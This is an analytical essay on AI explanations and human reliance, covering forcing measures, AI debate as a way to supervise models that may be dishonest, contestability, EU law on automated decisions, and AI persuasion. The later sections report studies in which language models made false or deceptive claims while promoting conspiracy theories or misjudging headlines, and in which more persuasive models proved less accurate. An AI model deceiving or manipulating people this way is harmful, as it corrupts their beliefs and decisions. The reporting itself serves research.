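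Forcing people to think for themselves doesn't always stop them from relying too much on AI. In the *AI Watchdog* (2026) experiment, 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues and the drug-choice experiment by Khanna and colleagues, everyone had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and they still relied on it too much.

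People who answer before seeing an AI's answer may also defend their own whether or not it is right. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles and then showed them an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, the students who were least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, while the most confident switched 35.9% of the time. Cohen and colleagues note that resisting the AI helps only when the AI is wrong.

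A disclaimer has a similar weakness if it makes people doubt every answer equally. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, an officer who became 10 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, would lose 6 points of accuracy. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several ways of curbing reliance on language models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that the methods reduced over-reliance but failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to follow the AI when it is right.

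A gentler form of forcing is to show people part of the AI's solution and let them finish it. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which this reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. A partial solution makes people think, but it also gives them less to check.

### Sources and inconsistencies

Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people answering general-knowledge questions rely less on a language model's wrong answers in particular. As Palod and colleagues summarise the main result, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

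These probably work for different reasons. A source lets people check the answer, and Fok and Weld count a passage from a trusted source among the few explanations that do. In the loan case, a link to the bank's record of the missed payment would let the applicant discover that the record belonged to someone else. But a source only helps if it exists and people open it, as shown by the lawyers who asked ChatGPT about an invented court case.

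An inconsistency, such as two statements that can't both be true, is a warning sign that people can spot without outside knowledge. Developers can avoid hiding inconsistencies, for example by asking the model the same question several times and showing people where its answers differ. This may not be popular, since the format that showed how far several traces agreed was nobody's favourite in Lim and colleagues' experiment.

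### A number in place of prose

An AI can also show people the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Cohen and colleagues compared this with written explanations in another experiment on visual puzzles, with 20 students per condition. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI got four of them wrong. Students who saw the AI's answer with a written explanation recovered from its mistakes in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), and students who saw its probabilities did so in 30 of 80 (37.5%).

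In an earlier abstract, Cohen, Feng and Bloch called the effect of fluent explanations a "Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that designs that showed or used the AI's uncertainty significantly improved accuracy and error recovery. The revised paper has a more cautious title and drops that claim. The differences in error recovery across the four kinds of AI support had a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the differences are real, they are large enough to matter, but 80 judgements from 20 people are weaker evidence than one judgement each from 80 people.

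In the third experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Explanations from a language model led to higher accuracy and better error recovery than probabilities or explanations written by experts. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one. The probabilities were also less useful because the language model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. Even when a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, people may not make better decisions. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions.

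The LSAT result is also a problem for the verifiability argument. Written explanations helped, yet Fok and Weld's table lists written reasons for logical-reasoning questions among the explanations that do not allow verification. It seems natural that they helped, since readers can compare an argument about a short text with the text itself. Fok and Weld's theory would be more useful if designers could use it to predict which explanations people will be able to check.

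If the probabilities are good, the system can also use them to decide when to involve a person. Cohen and colleagues used existing answers to the visual puzzles to calculate what would have happened if the system had kept the AI's answer when its top choice was well ahead of its second, and the student's answer otherwise. This policy would have given the highest accuracy of all, but nobody has tested it on new participants.

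### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues tested whether it helps to give people the case against an AI's answer as well as the case for it. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 per condition, and gave each eight problems based on a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

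In the table, "wrong among accepted" is the share of wrong answers among the answers people judged correct, which Palod and colleagues call false trust. Discrimination is again the difference between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Discrimination | Accuracy | Wrong among accepted |
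|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 6.2 points | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasons why it is correct | 74.0% | 42.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 20.8 points | 60.4% | 40.9% |

According to the abstract, only two-sided explanations "genuinely" improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this, because people did equally well with the full reasoning trace (p = 0.93 for accuracy). They rejected 53.1% of wrong answers with two-sided explanations and 46.0% with traces (another table in the paper implies 45%), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.139). They also accepted fewer right answers with two-sided explanations.

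The paper also claims that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. How false trust was measured also contributed, because the measure falls when people accept more right answers. One-sided explanations made people accept more wrong answers than no explanation did (58.0% compared with 54.2%), but false trust was lower because they also accepted many more right ones.

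Only two of the 12 comparisons of people's judgements were statistically significant, so either result could be due to chance. People were more accurate with two-sided explanations than with none (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones (p = 0.017). The second result is more useful to a designer who has already decided to include an explanation.

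It is also unclear how much people could learn from the counter-arguments. The model that wrote them had instructions to argue for and against every answer, right or wrong. For one integral that the AI had solved correctly, the counter-argument listed mistakes someone could make, such as a sign error, but identified none in the answer. Such a list helps people only if they notice that it is weaker than a real objection. Participants who said they already knew a problem's answer did worse with two-sided explanations (61.5% correct) than with no explanation (80.0%), though few participants said this.

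Designers who relied on helpfulness ratings would have chosen a different design. People called one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time, two-sided ones 72.4% and full traces 56.5%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right in 55.8% of their judgements. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and were right in 66.7%. A confusing trace may have been a useful sign that something had gone wrong.

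### Evidence without a recommendation

A two-sided explanation still comes with an answer that people may simply accept. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes leaving the answer out. In this approach, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the person picks a hypothesis, such as "this applicant will default", and asks the system for evidence for and against it. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend anything.

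Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this based on the weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight of a piece of evidence *e* for a hypothesis *h* is

$$\mathrm{woe}(h : e) = \ln \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose that 30% of people who default had missed a payment before, compared with 10% of people who repay. A missed payment then has a weight of ln 3 = 1.1 in favour of default. If 40% of defaulters and 80% of repayers have a steady job, a steady job has a weight of ln 0.5 = −0.7, against default. If the two features are independent within each group, a loan officer can add the weights, and the total of 0.4 slightly favours default. But if only one applicant in ten defaults, an applicant with both features has only a 14% chance of defaulting. An officer who weighs the evidence without knowing how common default is would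 reject many people who would have repaid.

Le and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions with evidence for and against hypotheses than with recommendations or with explanations alone. People also relied less on the AI, though this meant slightly more under-reliance than with recommendations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and participants engaged little with the evidence. Checking evidence takes effort, and leaving out the recommendation helps only if people use the evidence instead.

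### Two AI systems before a judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less decides between them. The idea is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer and replies to the judge's questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

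Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a text hidden from the judge. In this setting, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. By contrast, *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges and found that, without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

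More recent experiments with human judges are encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from the AI. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultancy did the most harm to people who started with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

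Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related question, such as whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported research. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

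The debate group's accuracy improved a lot, but it started well below chance. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom were right after the debate. That gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%, which includes chance. The group's final accuracy was only 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, which isn't a clear difference for groups of this size. When several people's judgements were combined by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When groups discussed the debate instead, the discussion did not improve accuracy.

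Language models were less reliable judges than people. When Carro and colleagues tested models without first giving them false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068) and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers therefore can't assume that debate will help an AI judge just because it helps people.

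Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because the AI has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person using AI typically has one model's answer to accept or reject, as in consultancy. But an ordinary assistant isn't assigned an answer to defend, so a fairer comparison might be what Kenton and colleagues call open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend.

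Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models without planted beliefs. Before seeing any debate, these models chose the right claim about 85% to 93% of the time. The human judges were right much less often after a debate, so they would have done better by copying any of the models. But copying works only if the AI answers honestly, and debate is meant for cases where people can't assume that.

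## Justifying a decision to the person it affects

People who judge a debate between AI systems can choose whether to accept what the systems tell them, but a loan applicant has no such choice about her score once the lender has used it to refuse her. She can only ask the lender to justify the refusal, and dispute the justification if it is bad.

To justify refusing a loan, a lender needs a norm, meaning a rule or standard for when refusal is right, and facts that show the applicant's case meets it. If the lender owes the applicant this justification, she also needs a way to dispute the norm or the facts. Henin and Le Métayer (2021), in *Beyond explainability*, likewise hold that a justification, unlike an explanation, refers to a standard outside the system.

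### Why a missed payment should count

The lender's attribution correctly shows that the missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 1.0, but it doesn't explain why a missed payment should count. The attribution is already exact, so more accuracy wouldn't supply that reason.

The lender could cite a norm, such as that it may refuse any loan on which it expects to lose money. Suppose 20% of past borrowers with her income, her debts and one missed payment defaulted, compared with 8% of similar borrowers with no missed payments. As before, a repaid loan earns the lender 1,000 and a default costs it 5,000. The lender would then lose an average of 200 (800 − 1,000) on a loan to someone like her and gain an average of 520 (920 − 400) on a loan to someone with no missed payments. Under this norm, the missed payment is a sufficient reason to refuse her.

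She can now dispute the lender's reasons. She might say that she never missed the payment, or that the 20% comes from only 15 borrowers. Or she might accept the figures but reject the norm, because she missed the payment while in hospital and thinks it unfair to judge her by people who were careless. The lender can settle the first two objections from its records, but not the third.

The justification alone isn't enough for her either. If the model had really refused her because of her postcode, the sum above would still be a reason to refuse her, but not the lender's reason. Even if she refuted it, the model would refuse her again. She therefore needs a faithful explanation to know which justification to dispute.

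### Working out which argument stands

Once both sides have given reasons, someone has to work out who is ahead. In *On the Acceptability of Arguments* (1995), the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to do this without looking at what the arguments are about. His method, abstract argumentation, needs only a list of arguments and a record of which attacks which. A set of arguments *S* defends an argument *a* if it attacks everything that attacks *a*. Write *F(S)* for all the arguments that *S* defends:

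$$F(S) = \{\,a : \text{every attacker of } a \text{ is attacked by some member of } S\,\}$$

The most cautious way to decide which arguments to accept is to start with the empty set and apply *F* until the set stops growing. The result is the grounded extension. The first round adds the arguments that have no attackers, the second adds the arguments those defend, and so on.

Suppose the lender and the applicant have made three arguments:

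- A, from the lender: she missed a payment, which shows that she is a risk.
- B, from the applicant: her bank caused the missed payment by failing to carry out her instruction to pay. This attacks A.
- C, from the lender: the bank's records show no error. This attacks B.

She then obtains a letter in which the bank admits the error. This is argument D, and it attacks C.

| Round | Accepted without the letter | Accepted with the letter |
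|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | C | D |
| 2 | A and C | B and D |
| 3 | No change | No change |

Without the letter, nothing attacks C, so C defeats B and the lender's argument, A, stands. The letter adds D, which defeats C, so B stands and defeats A. The lender then has to disregard the missed payment, which raises her score from −0.6 to 0.4, and she gets the loan. The lender could also tell her exactly what changed the decision, because the letter is the only difference between the two columns.

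The method assumes that we already know which arguments attack which, but this is often the main point in dispute. The lender might reply that the records are more reliable than a letter, so that C attacks D as well. Every argument then has an attacker, so none is accepted in the first round and the grounded extension is empty. Dung's less cautious definitions allow two consistent positions, A with C and B with D, but provide no basis for choosing between them. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the lender has to show that its ground for refusing is good, an undecided A isn't enough, and the refusal is unjustified. If she has to show that the ground is bad, the refusal stands. The rule that assigns the burden of proof is also a norm, and it has to come from outside the framework.

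### Letting a language model supply the arguments

Somebody also has to write the arguments down, which limited the method's use for years. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, gave this job to a language model. The model writes an argument for a claim and one against it, and can then do the same for each of those arguments. It also gives each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1. From there a fixed formula takes over and calculates the final strength of the claim. When an argument has only attackers, one such formula is

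$$\sigma(a) = \tau(a) \prod_{b \text{ attacks } a} \bigl(1 - \sigma(b)\bigr)$$

where *τ* is the starting strength and *σ* the final one. Suppose that A starts at 0.8, B at 0.7 and C at 0.9, and that an argument stands if it ends above 0.5.

| Starting strength of the letter | Final strength of C | Of B | Of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

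A convincing letter defeats the lender's argument, as in Dung's version, but if the model gives the same letter a strength of 0.30, the refusal stands.

This design is meant to make decisions contestable, meaning that people can dispute a decision and a successful dispute changes it. A formula calculates the final answer from the diagram of arguments, so the diagram faithfully explains that last step, which a reasoning trace may not do. Someone who disagrees can add an argument or correct the strength of an existing one, then recalculate. Freedman and colleagues proved that such changes move the result in the right direction, so a stronger objection to a claim can't help it. They also tested the method on claims adapted from three sets of questions, one of them medical, and found it roughly as accurate as asking the model directly or having it reason step by step.

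These are reasonable results for a first version, but the proof concerns the formula, the tests concern true or false claims, and neither involved people disputing decisions about themselves. The weak point is the starting strengths, which come from the language model. The diagram doesn't show why the letter got 0.30. If the applicant can change that number to 0.95, she can win whether or not the letter is genuine, but if only the lender can change it, she can't contest the step that decided her case. *Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante et al., 2024) argues that a contestable system must be able to assess people's objections and revise how it makes decisions. That seems right as a goal, but it is a position paper and doesn't show how well any system can assess objections.

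### What EU law requires

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

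These rights can also apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

The leading case on what the information must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because it showed CK to have very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal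 showed the opposite.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Its reason was that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling settles several practical points:

- The explanation must be concise, easy to access and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of her data the company used.
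- Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.
- For a profile like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.
- A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person gets to see. A national law can't rule out access in all such cases.

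For the loan, a counterfactual such as "with 7,500 less debt, we would have approved you" might therefore be enough. The words "actually applied" also legally require the explanation to be faithful, but it is less clear how CK could check that it is. The Vienna court's expert had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to give CK a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could verify what it told her. The Court didn't include this in its answer.

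The ruling also doesn't require a justification. CK can learn from a counterfactual what would have got her the contract, but not why those data should count. Article 22 entitles her to contest the decision, and she can raise that question when she does, but the article doesn't specify when a challenge should succeed.

### Article 86 and its date

Many decisions fall outside Article 22 because a person makes them with an AI's help. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers such decisions for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, other than critical infrastructure. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation using the system, if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main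 elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't include a right to contest the decision. Cobalt, another law firm, lists creditworthiness assessment among the Annex III uses, so Article 86 would apply to our lender.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, but left the date of Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, unchanged. However, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that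 until those rules apply, it has no high-risk system and owes nobody an explanation under Article 86. The amended text doesn't settle the question, so anyone who needs to rely on the right before December 2027 should expect this objection.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this would let a private lender keep using an unchanged scoring system from 2027 without ever owing an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR has no such exception for old systems, so an applicant refused by a fully automated decision would do better to rely on it, as CK did.

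### When explanations reduce appeals

An explanation can make people less likely to contest a decision, even though a right to an explanation is supposed to help them do so. UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment in which researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

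Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation. Both figures are above the middle of the scale, so people still leaned towards appealing.

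The researchers think the findings can help strengthen the legitimacy of AI-assisted rulings. They have a point, since appeals are slow and expensive, and someone who has lost a case fairly is better off knowing that it was fair. But appeals are also how courts correct their mistakes, so a drop in appeals is good only if the rulings were right. The average drop doesn't show whether they were. Suppose a court makes 100 unfavourable rulings, 20 of them wrong, and every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds.

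| What people receive | Appeals against the 80 right rulings | Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | All appeals | Wrong rulings left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 | 8 |
| An explanation that reassures everyone equally | 36 | 9 | 45 | 11 |
| An explanation that exposes bad grounds | 24 | 18 | 42 | 2 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by about the same amount, but one leaves more people with a wrong ruling, while the other helps most people with a wrong ruling get it corrected. Average trust has the same problem, because it can rise without being better warranted. To find out which kind of explanation they had, the Dublin researchers would need to give some people a mistaken ruling and see whether the explanation made those people more likely to appeal.

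Two of the results suggest that the explanations lowered the intention to appeal by reassuring people. A general account of how an AI works lowered that intention almost as much as the account of the recommendation did, even though it gives someone little help in finding a mistake in her own case. Feeling respected was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship. People deserve respect from a court, but a court can also show respect in a letter that defends a wrong ruling. The participants only imagined losing, and someone who has actually lost her home or custody of a child may read the explanation much more critically.

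### Fined by an algorithm

Researchers at Macquarie and Monash universities in Australia tested how 1,107 delivery riders responded to different explanations of a fine from an AI system, according to the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo. Some explanations covered only what had happened (the delivery was three minutes late, so the rules required a fine), while others added how the rider could have avoided the fine (by accepting only orders they could finish on time). Explanations were also either local, with data about the particular delivery, or global, with the general rule that late deliveries lead to fines.

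Riders accepted the fine more readily when the explanation was either counterfactual or local, but less readily when it was both. The researchers attribute this to cognitive overload, because riders had to consider an alternative and take in detailed data at the same time. That is possible, but one delay and one alternative don't seem like much to take in. Riders may also have felt lectured, since the combined explanation covered both what they had done wrong and what they should have done. The newspaper gives no effect sizes, so the drop could be small.

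As with the court rulings, higher acceptance benefits the platform but not necessarily the riders. None of the explanations gives a reason for fining a rider over a three-minute delay, or addresses the obvious objection that the restaurant was late with the food. The counterfactual makes this objection harder to raise because it attributes the delay to the rider's own choice of orders. A rider who accepts it may learn how to avoid the next fine without asking whether this one was fair.

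### Deciders who would rather not know

To justify a decision, someone at the lender must also know the reasons for it, and that person may prefer not to know them. An Infobae summary from *Harvard Business Review* describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans with the help of an AI. They could look at why the AI had rated one applicant as riskier than another, but often chose not to, even though the explanation might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating.

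Loan officers were more likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on whether the loan was repaid. If they had skipped it only because they found it useless or dull, we might expect the opposite, since officers paid for repayment have more reason to want information about risk. Chan interprets this as people avoiding information that could complicate their decision or make them morally uncomfortable. An officer who learns that the AI has marked an applicant down for race has to either override a prediction she thinks will earn her money or go along with something she knows is wrong. If she doesn't look, she can follow the AI with a clear conscience. The summary doesn't report how many people took part or how often they skipped the explanation, so we can't tell how common this is.

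This is a problem for the right to human intervention. An applicant who contests a refusal may reach an officer who has never looked at the reasons and has a financial motive not to. Chan concludes that companies can't let individuals choose whether to use explanations when their incentives favour wilful blindness. A lender could require the officer who reviews a complaint to read the explanation and write down why the grounds are good, and pay her the same whether or not she upholds the refusal.

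## Telling persuasion from explanation

A chatbot that talks a refused loan applicant out of her appeal may have informed her or only reassured her, and the same is true of the explanations of court rulings in the Dublin experiment. Telling the two apart matters more now that, in text conversations, AI systems persuade people better than trained human persuaders do.

### Against champion debaters and canvassers

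*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with someone who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

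| Persuaders | Who they were | Shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | The 87 best from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters | 9.7 points |
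| AI | Models from four developers | About 12.9 points |

The human debaters chose the topics, got about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Before the second experiment, they spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching raised their persuasive effect by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average, after allowing for chance.

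The fourth experiment measured donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The sums were also tiny, and the canvassers had to type rather than talk.

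Most of the effect on opinions had faded at follow-up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. These results are for single conversations, and nobody has yet tested what repeated conversations would do.

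An older model did less well. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. It won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21. It generally scored higher than the humans for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but no higher on most measures of substance. The model's age may not be the only reason for the weaker result, because the raters judged who won each debate, while the newer experiments measured how much people's own opinions changed.

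### Long messages, sent at once

In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore added an AI made to write about 55 words per message and take about 92 seconds. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller than the unrestricted AI's and the same as the coached debaters' (a difference of 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

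They think the number of factual claims explains this. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. People also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and how much they learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for enjoyment and feeling understood.

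The experiment is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from delivering a lot of text quickly, but weaker evidence that it comes from the number of claims. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but persuaded people no better. It also had more turns, an average of 6.4 compared with the debaters' 4.7.

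### What makes a model more persuasive

The restricted AI shows the effect of making a model write less. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already tested what makes models more persuasive, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the main training | 1.6 points |
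| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, with open models | 2.3 points |
| The same, with models the developers had already finished | 0.6 points |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 points |

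The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in their post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. This difference had a larger effect on persuasion than the 3.2 points the researchers estimated for a hundredfold increase in computation. Smaller developers can also produce persuasive AI. Choosing among drafts raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Personalisation, which many people worry about, had surprisingly little effect.

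Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to a fact-checking model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

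This doesn't show that the false claims made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, though, inaccurate claims had no added effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims may appear because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a short conversation runs out of true ones.

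### Towards the truth and away from it

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, replicated the effect and tested whether AI could also increase belief. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. The model's instructions allowed it to lie, except where the table notes otherwise. A fact-check of the theories named in the first three experiments rated 91% of them false.

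| Model | Fall in belief when arguing against | Rise in belief when arguing for | Advantage for arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 11.0 | 4.6 | +6.4 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | +9.2 | 88.6% |
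| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 | 82.1% |

The first two rows show no clear advantage for the truth. In both experiments, people rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger. But in the first experiment, the AI shifted beliefs by 40 points or more in 16% of people when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. People's willingness to post about the theory on social media also changed much more when the AI argued against it.

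Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but left it about as effective at debunking them. In 15% of conversations, it failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was asked to promote, and people's belief in them fell by 14.0 points.

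### False explanations for headlines

An explanation is especially useful for misleading people because it looks like help. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines from 1 to 5, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. About half the verdicts were wrong. An explanation counted as deceptive if it argued that a true headline was false or a false one true.

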